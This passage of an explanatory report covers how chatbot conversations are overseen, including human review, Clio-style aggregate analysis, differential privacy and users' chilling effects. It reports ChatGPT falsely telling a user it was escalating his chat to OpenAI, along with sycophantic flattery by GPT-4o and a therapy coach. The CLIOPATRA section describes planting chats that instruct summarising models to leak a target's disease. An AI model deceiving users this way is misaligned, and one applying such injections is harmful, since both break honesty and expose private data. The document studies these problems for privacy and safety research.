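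The most intrusive case involves Meta's smart glasses. In February 2026, workers at Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they had labelled footage of people having sex, using the toilet and handling bank details. Meta says it blurs faces before review, but workers disputed how well this works, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open*. British and Kenyan regulators began inquiries, and a class action followed. Fortune (2026) reports that the amended complaint also covers bystanders. Opt-in rules for the wearer cannot protect bystanders, who have not agreed to anything. The same is true of people whom users describe in chats.

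The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* recounts that Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the reports. Sama then issued 1,108 redundancy notices. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Whatever the reason, other contractors may now hesitate to speak up. Reviewers are often the first to notice identifying details getting through, so they need a safe way to report it.

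### A coaching service with known therapists

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, has an AI coach for clients to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations in ten months without having a clinician approve every reply.

The oversight has three layers. Before release, psychologists write the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, change medication or handle a crisis, and the company tests it on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking too much of a prescribed drug.

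During each conversation, a second language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests sources of support. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist through an online portal. The therapist then decides whether to restore access.

Afterwards, software scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety, and psychologists and social workers read some of them. They prioritize safety incidents, read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and read a random sample of the rest. Only designated quality staff and the client's own therapist may read individual conversations.

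Reviewers confirmed problems in low-scoring conversations about four times as often as in the others. The scores therefore help reviewers use their time well, but the software may still miss most of the problems. Suppose it gives low scores to 5 percent of conversations, and reviewers find faults in 20 percent of those and in 5 percent of the rest. More than four-fifths of the faulty conversations would then have normal scores, which is why reviewers also need the random sample.

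The software also found that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9 percent of conversations, and that 64.9 percent ended with the client more motivated or ready to act. There was no comparison group, and a coach that agreed with everything might do well on both measures.

The changes that followed human review are better evidence that reading helped. Reviewers noticed that the system was unnecessarily sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the thresholds. Reviewers also found that the coach was taking clients' side in conflicts with other people. The company traced this partly to the amount of earlier conversation the coach could see, which led it to gradually adopt the client's view. Giving it less of the history improved its scores for avoiding flattery.

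Scult and colleagues do not report how many conversations clinicians read, how many dangerous ones the system missed, or whether clients could refuse review. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise it or collaborate with it.

Even so, review is easier to justify here than with a general chatbot. The client already has a therapist, who owes them confidentiality and knows them in a way that a company's reviewer does not. In terms of contextual integrity, the conversation stays within the setting of care. US health privacy rules also generally allow providers to use patient records for quality assessment without asking each patient. A ChatGPT user has no such relationship with a contractor who reviews conversations, and may have come for help with a spreadsheet and then mentioned a divorce.

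### What reading can reveal

Flattery can be hard to see in a single reply. In one of Grow Therapy's test conversations, a simulated client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The AI coach sympathises and asks what the friend has done. By its fourth reply, it is assuring the client that they have been more than patient and are right to protect themselves, although the client has given only one side of the story. Software marked the conversation as unacceptable, but clinicians had already set it up to check for flattery. Human reviewers are most useful for noticing faults that nobody has yet set up the software to find.

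OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users too much. Automated tests and trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery. People often like being flattered, so their ratings are a poor substitute for independent readers.

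A chatbot can also mislead someone gradually. In 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had made a major mathematical discovery. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. When he finally became suspicious, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. A reviewer who saw only that message might have thought ChatGPT was acting responsibly. The deception became clear because Brooks gave the whole record to outsiders, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

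### Donated chats and simulated users

Donations like Brooks's have a strong moral basis, because the user knows what the conversation contains before deciding to share it. Reviewers can use them to prove that a fault exists but not to estimate how common it is, since people are more likely to donate a conversation after something has gone badly wrong.

Researchers can also ask for consent in advance. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their chats, and gathered about a million conversations. The users were not typical, because they had to find the service on a site for AI developers. Later research found personal details in many of the chats, often in unexpected places such as text that users wanted translated. Some of those details may have been about people who never agreed to take part.

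Simulated users avoid the privacy problem and can repeat the same conversation hundreds of times, so they are well suited to checking whether a fix has worked. But a designer has to decide how the simulated user behaves, and one who has never seen a case like Brooks's may not think to create a user who asks for reassurance 50 times. Grow Therapy's psychologists based their test cases on patterns in real conversations, so their simulations partly depended on access to private conversations.

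A company could therefore start with simulated users and automated summaries of many chats, and read real ones to look for faults that those methods miss. To get a fairer sample than donations provide, it could pick users at random after a conversation ends, show them the text with names removed, and ask whether a reviewer may read it. Users who refuse may have had the most troubling conversations. The company could estimate how much this skews the sample by using software to score both the shared and the withheld chats, without anyone reading the withheld ones.

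## How much can be learned without anyone reading a conversation?

Many safety questions about a chatbot concern its users as a whole, such as whether people have started asking for a new kind of dangerous help. A company can answer some of these with aggregate-only analysis, in which software summarises many conversations and staff see only patterns and counts. This intrudes on users' privacy much less than human review does, as long as the summaries don't reveal what any one person wrote.

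### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it processes a large sample of chats. One chat might be from a user asking Claude how to look after a father with dementia in a small village.

1. A small model answers set questions about each chat, such as what the user wants, under instructions to leave out private details. This chat might become "advice on caring for a parent with dementia". Software also records simple facts, such as the language and the number of messages.
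2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. One person's hundred chats about the same thing therefore can't form a group.
4. A larger model looks at a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
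5. A final model rates each summary for privacy from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that contain private information.

Clio then arranges the groups into broad and narrow topics that staff can browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 chats cost about $49. A person who spent five minutes on each chat would need about four years of full-time work to read them all.

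To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94 percent of them under the right topic. On a similar set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84 percent, perhaps partly because some of the categories overlapped. Clio is designed to avoid human readers, but checking it on real chats still required some. They compared 200 chats with Clio's descriptions and judged 96 percent of the descriptions accurate.

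The team ran an automated privacy check on 5,000 real chats and found that about 10 percent contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After the first step, about 1.5 percent of the descriptions still contained such details, and none of the final group summaries scored below 4 for privacy. These results depend on the accuracy of the model that did the rating, which was 98 percent on a set of test examples.

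### Can someone extract a private fact from a summary?

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that the automated check can fail badly when someone tries to fool it. The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, using public chats mixed with artificial medical ones. The attacker knows a user's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to learn the user's disease.

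The attacker plants fake chats that mention the known details about the target and instruct Clio's models to reveal the target's disease. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 chats, the attacker plants 49. If the target's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary. Otherwise, Clio discards the group. The minimum size, which is meant to hide individuals, therefore helps the attacker confirm that the target is in the group.

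With Claude models and a sample of 1,000 chats, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39 percent of targets, compared with 22 percent for an educated guess. A more cautious version, which gave an answer only when a summary named a disease, did so for 17 percent of targets and was right every time. A later test across four families of models produced 163 summaries that leaked a disease. The privacy check flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score, often because they contained no names.

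The attack weakens as the sample grows. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked on 26 percent of targets in a sample of 1,000 chats, 8 percent in 10,000 and 2 percent in 100,000.

In August 2026, Anthropic published summaries from a trial with outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* explains that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They used Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio, and never saw the conversations.

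Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed. Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible but impractical, because attackers would not know the study period in advance, most of their chats would miss the random sample, and staff check every summary before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's details early enough to attack it.

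The Imperial College audit does not settle this, because the team worked from finished summaries and did not plant any chats. Random sampling is a better defence. If a study draws 250,000 chats from 100 million, each chat has a 1 in 400 chance of being selected. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so an attack on one particular person would nearly always fail. An attacker willing to expose any of thousands of people would have better odds. A company that analysed every chat would lose this protection.

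### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires the result of an analysis to be almost as likely without any one person's chat as with it, so that the result reveals very little about that chat. The formal condition is:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the analysis, x and x′ are two collections of chats that differ by one chat, and E is any set of possible results. ε (epsilon) limits how much one chat can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Leaving δ aside, adding a chat can make a result at most about 4 percent more likely when ε is 0.04, and at most nearly 150 times as likely when ε is 5.

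An analysis meets this condition by adding random noise, which protects individuals but also hides rare dangers. If a company counts the chats that mention a certain poison and adds standard noise for an ε of 0.04, the count will typically be off by about 25. That hardly matters if the true number is 40,000, but it makes a count of 3 useless.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to chatbot conversations at Google. Urania groups chats much as Clio does, but adds noise when it chooses the centre of each group and when it measures the group's size. For a sample of chats in each group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a summary from the most common keywords alone. Because that model never receives the chats, an instruction planted in a chat cannot make it copy out somebody's words.

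Urania's privacy protections cause a large loss of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on the same public chats. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania captured about 72 percent of the topics and produced around 3,700 groups. At the strongest, it captured 8 percent and produced about 300 groups. Even that setting has a total ε of about 5, a fairly loose guarantee. The team could not tell which topics had disappeared, but small groups are the most vulnerable to noise, so rare topics were probably among the first lost.

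Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, which gives far too little privacy protection for normal use, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent against Clio. Kairouz co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent comparison, but the result is what one would expect from the mathematics.

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user, so someone who discusses the same illness in ten chats could have an effective ε ten times as high.

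A very large sample can make up for much of the noise. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. It described about 800 groups with a total ε of no more than 0.04, and nobody looked at any prompt or image. However, it studied popular uses such as marketing and viral trends and excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations, so the same method would be much less useful for finding a handful of people making fake identity documents.

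Group summaries also can't easily show how two facts are related, such as whether a chatbot agrees with false beliefs more often in long chats. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having analysts list their questions in advance. Software sorts each chat into categories relevant to those questions, then produces a table of artificial records with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. On a public set of chats, SHIP's answers to factual questions were 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method. It still has trouble with long conversations that keep changing topic.

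### What aggregate studies have found about safety

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looked for signs that the chatbot might undermine people's ability to think and decide for themselves. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The study estimates that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Cases in which users actually seemed to lose some autonomy were rarer.

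The study also found that risk varied greatly by subject. Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations but involved very little risk. Knowing how risk varies helps a company decide where to improve its model. Human readers would have struggled to discover this pattern, because they would have had to open about 1,300 random chats to find each severe case of potential distortion.

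The exact rates are less certain, as with OpenAI's suicide estimate. A false-positive rate of 0.05 percent would account for about two-thirds of the 76,000. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers warns that Insights tends to interpret chats too negatively, for instance by describing ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It will also report a problem in every conversation if a researcher asks it to. Anthropic therefore advises against using the size of these groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends sorting chats into fixed categories instead.

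Nobody in the trial could open a chat to check whether a description was accurate. The outside researchers tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Reading a small sample, with users' consent, would help catch such errors. Trends are more reliable than single figures. If the same software finds twice as much flattery after an update, something has probably changed, even if both figures are too high.

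Very rare problems are hard to measure too. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking its election rules appeared in about 0.002 percent of the 250,000 conversations analyzed, which implies only about five cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.0006 and 0.005 percent. The finding is still good evidence that such requests are rare.

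OpenAI has done similar work. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* states that the researchers did not read any messages. According to Harvard, they analysed about 1.1 million conversations after software had removed personal details and models had sorted the messages into categories. UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* adds that the researchers could run only approved queries, which returned results for groups of at least 100 users. The study examined what people use ChatGPT for rather than how often it harms them, but a company could use the same method to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

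In the original Clio paper, Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's view of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. By correcting the cause of false flags like these, a company can prevent thousands more without anyone opening the conversations. But the comparison won't reveal mistakes that the classifiers and the other model both make.

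### From a group to a person

A summary might show that 100 people asked a chatbot last week how to get a lorry past the barriers around a Christmas market. The company can then improve the chatbot's refusals, adjust its classifiers and tell the police that interest in this method has grown, without naming anyone. But most of the 100 may be novelists, security staff or people who have just watched the news. If one of the 100 is planning an attack, the company can't stop that person unless it can trace the summary back to an account.

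An attacker with an unusual idea would not appear in Clio's summary, because a group of one is too small to include. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic deals with part of this problem by running Clio differently for safety work. It drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. In one case, this exposed a network of accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so judging each one separately would have missed the network. Staff investigated the accounts before banning them.

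Aggregate analysis becomes individual surveillance once staff can use a result to single out a person for investigation or punishment. The company is then treating everyone in a group as a suspect, and some people will have been put there by mistake. In Anthropic's checks, about 3 percent of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there. Anthropic does not automatically punish users for being in a group, which is a necessary safeguard.

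A short summary is often much less intrusive than a full transcript, but "plans to leave a violent husband", attached to a named account, still reveals the most private part of the conversation. The conditions for human review should therefore apply as soon as a staff member wants to move from looking at a group to looking at an individual account, which means leaving most spam to software.

Research also needs to be kept separate from enforcement. When a research run reveals violations, Anthropic shares the aggregate results with its Safeguards team. These results do not identify anyone, but the team could presumably search for the same topic with the version of Clio that does identify people. Deleting the links to accounts before a research run would prevent anyone from using the research data itself to identify suspects, but it would not prevent a new search.

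### When the company can't read the chats

Some services are designed so that the provider can't go back and read a conversation. Ordinary end-to-end encryption, which protects messages between two people, is not enough for a chatbot, because the model has to process the words. Instead, the model can run on the user's own device or in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that is meant to keep its contents hidden even from the company that runs the machine. Chen and colleagues mention a Google system that summarises chats inside such an environment and then applies differential privacy to the totals.

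With zero data retention, the provider processes the conversation on its own servers but does not store it afterwards. Anthropic offers this to some business customers and excludes them from Clio, so it lacks even aggregate findings about them.

It also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives the example of criminals stealing a business customer's login details, which is hard to notice without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour. In September, Anthropic announced a system that will store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while still letting safeguards detect misuse. This keeps a business's secrets off Anthropic's servers. It may protect employees less, since an employer that holds the records might be able to read them.

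Several protections can still work when nobody at the provider can review a chat:

- The chatbot can refuse to help with an attack, and can offer a helpline to someone in distress.
- A classifier can run alongside the model and end a dangerous conversation.
- The company can look for suspicious payments or an unusual volume of messages, although this is more likely to reveal spam than a planned shooting.
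- Users can choose to send in a conversation, either to report a fault or to appeal against a penalty.

If no one reads the conversations, no one at the company can check whether an alert is a false alarm. Without stored chats, the software would also miss warning signs spread over several weeks, unless it saved some information from earlier chats.

A provider could make an exception and unseal a conversation when its risk score is extremely high. That would allow human review of the worst cases, but users would have to trust the company not to lower the threshold later. It seems reasonable for some services to reject such an exception, because someone hiding from an abusive partner or living under a hostile government may need to know that nobody can read the conversation. Without the exception, some people will describe a real attack and no one will find out.

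### Which questions need a reader?

Several common safety questions give a company no reason to open a chat, because aggregate analysis can answer them.

| Safety question | Does a person need to read private chats? |
|---|---|
| Which harmless topics often set off the alarm? | No |
| Did an update make the chatbot flatter people more? | No, if the same software measures both versions |
| Is a new kind of misuse spreading? | Not to notice it, but perhaps to understand it |
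| How common is a rare harm? | A small sample, with consent, to check the software |
| Are many accounts working together to send spam? | Usually not, though the company needs a link to the accounts |
| Does this user intend to hurt someone? | Yes, if the company may go to the police |

The answers assume that the software is reasonably accurate and that the pattern is common enough to survive the privacy protections.

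## Do people say less when they expect to be read?

Human review works only if people keep telling chatbots what they are thinking. If users expect a stranger to read their messages, some may hold back lawful speech or questions because they fear being watched or punished. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Studies of web searches and medical care suggest the effect is real, though probably smaller than people predict when asked. Evidence about chatbots is still limited.

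### What people tell chatbots now

The most direct evidence comes from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), which describes a study of Sona, a mental health chatbot. The app told participants that a member of the clinical team would try to contact them if their answers raised safety concerns, then asked how often they had thought they would be better off dead or had thought of hurting themselves. In the first group, 81 of 624 people (13 percent) reported such thoughts. In the second group, all of whom had at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 133 of 650 (20 percent) reported them, and the group's chats set off another 50 alerts over the next month.

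So the prospect of a call did not silence everyone. Many people also kept using Sona after an alert. Of the people clinicians failed to reach, 48 of 56 in the first group and 55 of 99 in the second chatted with Sona again.

This is observed behaviour, which is stronger evidence than people's guesses about what they would do. But the study had no comparison group whose members knew that nobody would call. The results would look the same even if as many people had hidden their suicidal thoughts as disclosed them. Some participants were also surprised when a clinician contacted them, even though they remembered reading that it might happen, and people who don't expect a call have no reason to hold back.

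Some may have held back once they were talking to a person. In the first group, 22 people who had reported these thoughts in the app agreed to answer a clinician's questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Fifteen of them said no to every question. The clinician's questions differed from the app's, which could explain part of the gap, but people may also find it easier to tick a box than to tell a stranger on the phone. In the second group, one participant texted a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans, then denied any suicidal intent when the police visited.

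Experiments that vary what users know about a chatbot have mostly measured feelings. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot that claimed to remember earlier chats with one that presented itself as a stranger each time. People whose first conversation was about emotions felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When the first conversation was about facts, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the chatbot that claimed to remember more. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 students to imagine a university chatbot. A promise to protect their data made students feel much better protected, but nobody typed anything personal, so the study can't show whether they would have disclosed more.

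People who worry about privacy often confide in chatbots anyway. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some women feared that the government might subpoena their chats about abortion or that the chatbot might flag them, but participants still shared sensitive details. Perhaps the fear has little effect, or participants left out the details that worried them most.

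The users safety teams most want to help may be especially sensitive to being read. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought emotional support from AI. Of these, 21.3 percent said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that going into hospital would leave their husband, who had Alzheimer's, without care.

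The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who is thinking about suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues turned the rankings into a score, with higher numbers meaning a stronger preference for crisis resources or a human over more conversation with the chatbot. This preference was weaker among people at higher risk. The average score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. These are stated preferences, and the survey did not test whether anyone would say less under human review.

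### Searches after Snowden

In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from large internet companies. The news reached the public suddenly, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after.

Jonathon Penney (2016) counted views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views had been rising but dropped abruptly in June 2013, by roughly 20 to 30 percent depending on the calculation, and then kept declining. Less sensitive articles did not show the same drop. The main weakness is that interest in terrorism depends on the news. The Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months earlier and probably sent many readers to these articles, so some decline was likely anyway. Page views also can't show who stopped reading or why.

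In 2014, Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews released a similar study of Google searches, followed in 2017 by a larger version covering 41 countries. They compared neutral search terms with terms that people might want to hide from the government or from their friends. Searches for the sensitive terms fell by a few percent relative to the neutral ones. This comparison helps rule out a general decline in searching. But the data came from Google Trends, which shows only how popular a term is relative to other searches, not how many people stopped searching for it.

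Surveys produce much larger figures. When Penney (2017) asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to government monitoring, 62 percent said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 78 percent said they would be more careful. In a Swiss survey by Latzer and colleagues (2020), between 20 and 45 percent reported holding back, depending on the activity.

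Survey figures and search figures measure different things. Someone who avoids one search in fifty might say in a survey that surveillance had changed their behaviour, though their searches would fall by only 2 percent. People also often predict their own behaviour badly, and a question about surveillance makes them think about it more than they normally would.

The strongest experiment falls between the two kinds of evidence. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, 2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt included a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. A random 70 percent of the prompts also drew attention to companies or governments collecting people's data. For example, one version of an article covered new abortion bans in US states, while the other covered women who deleted period-tracking apps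 because of the bans.

After a reminder about data collection, the same people felt less comfortable sharing their opinions, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13 percent for searching for sensitive information and by 23 percent for giving personal details. If 70 percent would normally feel comfortable searching, a 13 percent fall in the odds would reduce that to about 67 percent.

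The effect is small but well supported, because each participant was compared with themselves. The study measured slightly more than opinion, since participants had to paste in a search result to count as comfortable searching. However, the two versions of an article described somewhat different events, so participants may have reacted to more than the surveillance. People who received more reminders in total were not consistently less comfortable than others, so the effect may fade between reminders. Chatbot users might be guarded for a few days after reading about an arrest and then relax.

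Information about data collection does not always have this effect. In a study of 500 mostly female Austrian students, which Festic and colleagues summarise, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) found that teaching people about it had no significant effect on their behaviour.

### When the listener might tell someone

A chatbot with human reviewers is more like a doctor who may have to break confidentiality than like a search engine, because people confide in both and both may act on what they are told. Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 Californian teenagers to hear a recorded visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or made no promise. Either promise raised the share willing to discuss sensitive matters from 39 to about 47 percent. The exceptions seemed to matter more for willingness to return to the doctor, which was 72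 percent after the complete promise and 62 percent after the limited one.

The teenagers were still only saying what they would do with an imaginary doctor. Their answers suggest that being honest about the limits of confidentiality discourages some teenagers, but that promising limited confidentiality is much better than saying nothing about it.

Fear of disclosure can also keep people from raising subjects that a disclosure rule does not cover. Reddy and colleagues (2002) asked 950 girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents when it prescribed them contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services or delay tests and treatment. Some would put off tests for sexually transmitted diseases, although the rule would not have applied to those. A chatbot company that refers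 only planned violence to the police could similarly discourage users from mentioning an addiction or an abusive partner.

Patients in danger sometimes hide it. Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed 26 people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a health questionnaire. Some said they had no such thoughts when they filled it in. Others had hidden them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control of what happened next. Interviews with 26 people can explain why patients hide suicidal thoughts, but not how many do. Cheon and colleagues cite this study in support of keeping self-harm cases away from the police. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that 988, the US suicide and crisis line, treats the police as a last resort, but that fear of an unwanted intervention still keeps some people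 from calling.

Students who know that software monitors them describe similar caution. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, 58 percent of students whose schools used such software agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because of it. Eighty percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. These answers are also self-reported, and being more careful can mean not looking up games in class.

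An experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014) comes closer to the question of human review. They had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer and led some of them to believe that a person was controlling it. *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2025) reports that people who believed they were talking only to a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and made less effort to look good. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. This is unusually good evidence because it includes how people behaved.

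A person who controls a conversation differs somewhat from a stranger who might read it later. The interviewer also predates today's chatbots, and newer evidence is mixed. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 participants told a chatbot more when it was introduced as human, even though they knew it was a machine. The sample is very small, and a friendly human name doesn't make people fear that someone will call the police.

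If Lucas and colleagues are right, human review weakens one of the reasons people confide in chatbots. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32 percent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from someone such as a close friend, parent or doctor. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and benefits from worries about it, but Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, makes a similar point in University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. She thinks people are more likely to confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and believe it won't judge them or turn others against them.

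### Did duty-to-warn laws lead to more killings?

In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, Edwards (2011) estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicide rates by about 5 percent, or a little over four deaths per million people a year. The Journal of Law and Economics published a later version, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014).

American states adopted these rules at different times, and some only permitted therapists to warn. Edwards compared homicide rates within each state before and after the change, using data from 1981 to 2003. In simplified form, the model is:

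ln(homicide rate) = α × mandatory law + β × permissive law + controls + state effect + year effect + error

The state effect removes permanent differences between states, such as Louisiana always having more killings than Vermont. The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country equally. The controls include income, unemployment, police spending and measures of cocaine use. α measures the remaining change in homicide associated with a mandatory law, and an α of 0.05 means a rise of about 5 percent. The estimate for permissive laws, β, was too uncertain to show whether these laws had any effect.

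Edwards suggests several ways a duty to warn could backfire. Patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy. Therapists may turn away risky patients, or avoid asking about violence so that they never learn anything that would trigger the duty. In each case, someone who might have calmed down with treatment goes without it. Edwards cites surveys in which 25 percent of therapists in 1978 and 60 percent in 1993 said patients had become more reluctant to talk about such matters. Therapists had reason to exaggerate, since the laws made them easier to sue. Edwards also does not separate the effect of patients' silence, which would be a chilling effect, from the effect of therapists' caution, which would not.

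Some of the other checks support the result. When Edwards left out killings in which the killer and victim were strangers, since a patient could hardly have named those victims in advance, the estimated effect rose by about seven percentage points. Edwards also found no similar link between the laws and manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, which makes it less likely that the laws simply coincided with a crime wave.

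But there are good reasons for doubt. More than half of the mandatory rules on Edwards's list date from 1985 to 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in many American cities. Edwards allowed each state its own trend, but that may not capture a sudden local rise in murders among drug dealers. The classification of states is also debatable. Edwards counts Alabama and Georgia as mandatory because their courts had suggested they would impose a duty in the right case.

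The size of the effect is hard to believe too. Edwards cites British research finding that people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10 percent of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by such patients would have to rise by half to increase all homicides by 5 percent. The relevant group could be larger, since it also includes people who avoided treatment because of the law. Even so, many patients had probably never heard of the rule, so an effect this large would be surprising.

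The method has another weakness that economists recognised more widely after Edwards published. It relies partly on comparing states that adopt a law with states that already have one. If a law's effect grows over time, as Edwards's figures loosely suggest, this can distort the estimate in either direction.

Edwards's study is therefore a reason to be cautious about forcing companies to report threats, but it is not strong evidence that reporting causes deaths. It is also less relevant to what American chatbot companies do now, because the law generally permits them to go to the police in an emergency, which is closer to the permissive rules. And a duty to warn can do this kind of damage only if it disrupts treatment that works, and nobody has shown that an ordinary chatbot prevents violence as well as a therapist does.

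### Silence, vagueness, moving elsewhere and giving up

People who expect someone to read their chats may avoid a dangerous subject, write about it more vaguely, switch to an unmonitored tool, or give up a harmful plan. These responses have very different consequences.

Holding back is worst for people who have nobody else to tell. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a woman who later died. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, about 16 percent said AI was their only source of support, and 70 percent of those people had thought about suicide in the past year. If they stop confiding in a chatbot, it can't suggest that they talk to a friend, and no reviewer will see that they need help.

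Vaguer wording is harder to notice, but some users already obscure details for ordinary privacy reasons. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 22 percent of people who used chatbots at work said they always altered sensitive information before entering it, and 29 percent said they never used a chatbot with such information. Removing a client's name does little harm, but a suicidal user who writes only that "things are hard" will get a less useful answer and may not trigger an alert. A vague message can also make a harmless person look worse by leaving out details that would explain it.

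There is some evidence that people move elsewhere. Festic and colleagues summarise a study by Rosso and colleagues (2020), which found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, began to rise faster in June 2013, so some of the searches that Google lost may have moved there. Chatbot users can switch to another company or run a model on their own computer, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another ChatGPT account. Moving can benefit users if it leads them to better help. According to KEYT, 51 percent of AI users said they would be much more likely to consult a human lawyer if they knew that a court could demand their chats. But someone who moves to a chatbot without safeguards may lose helpline referrals and refusals as well as human review.

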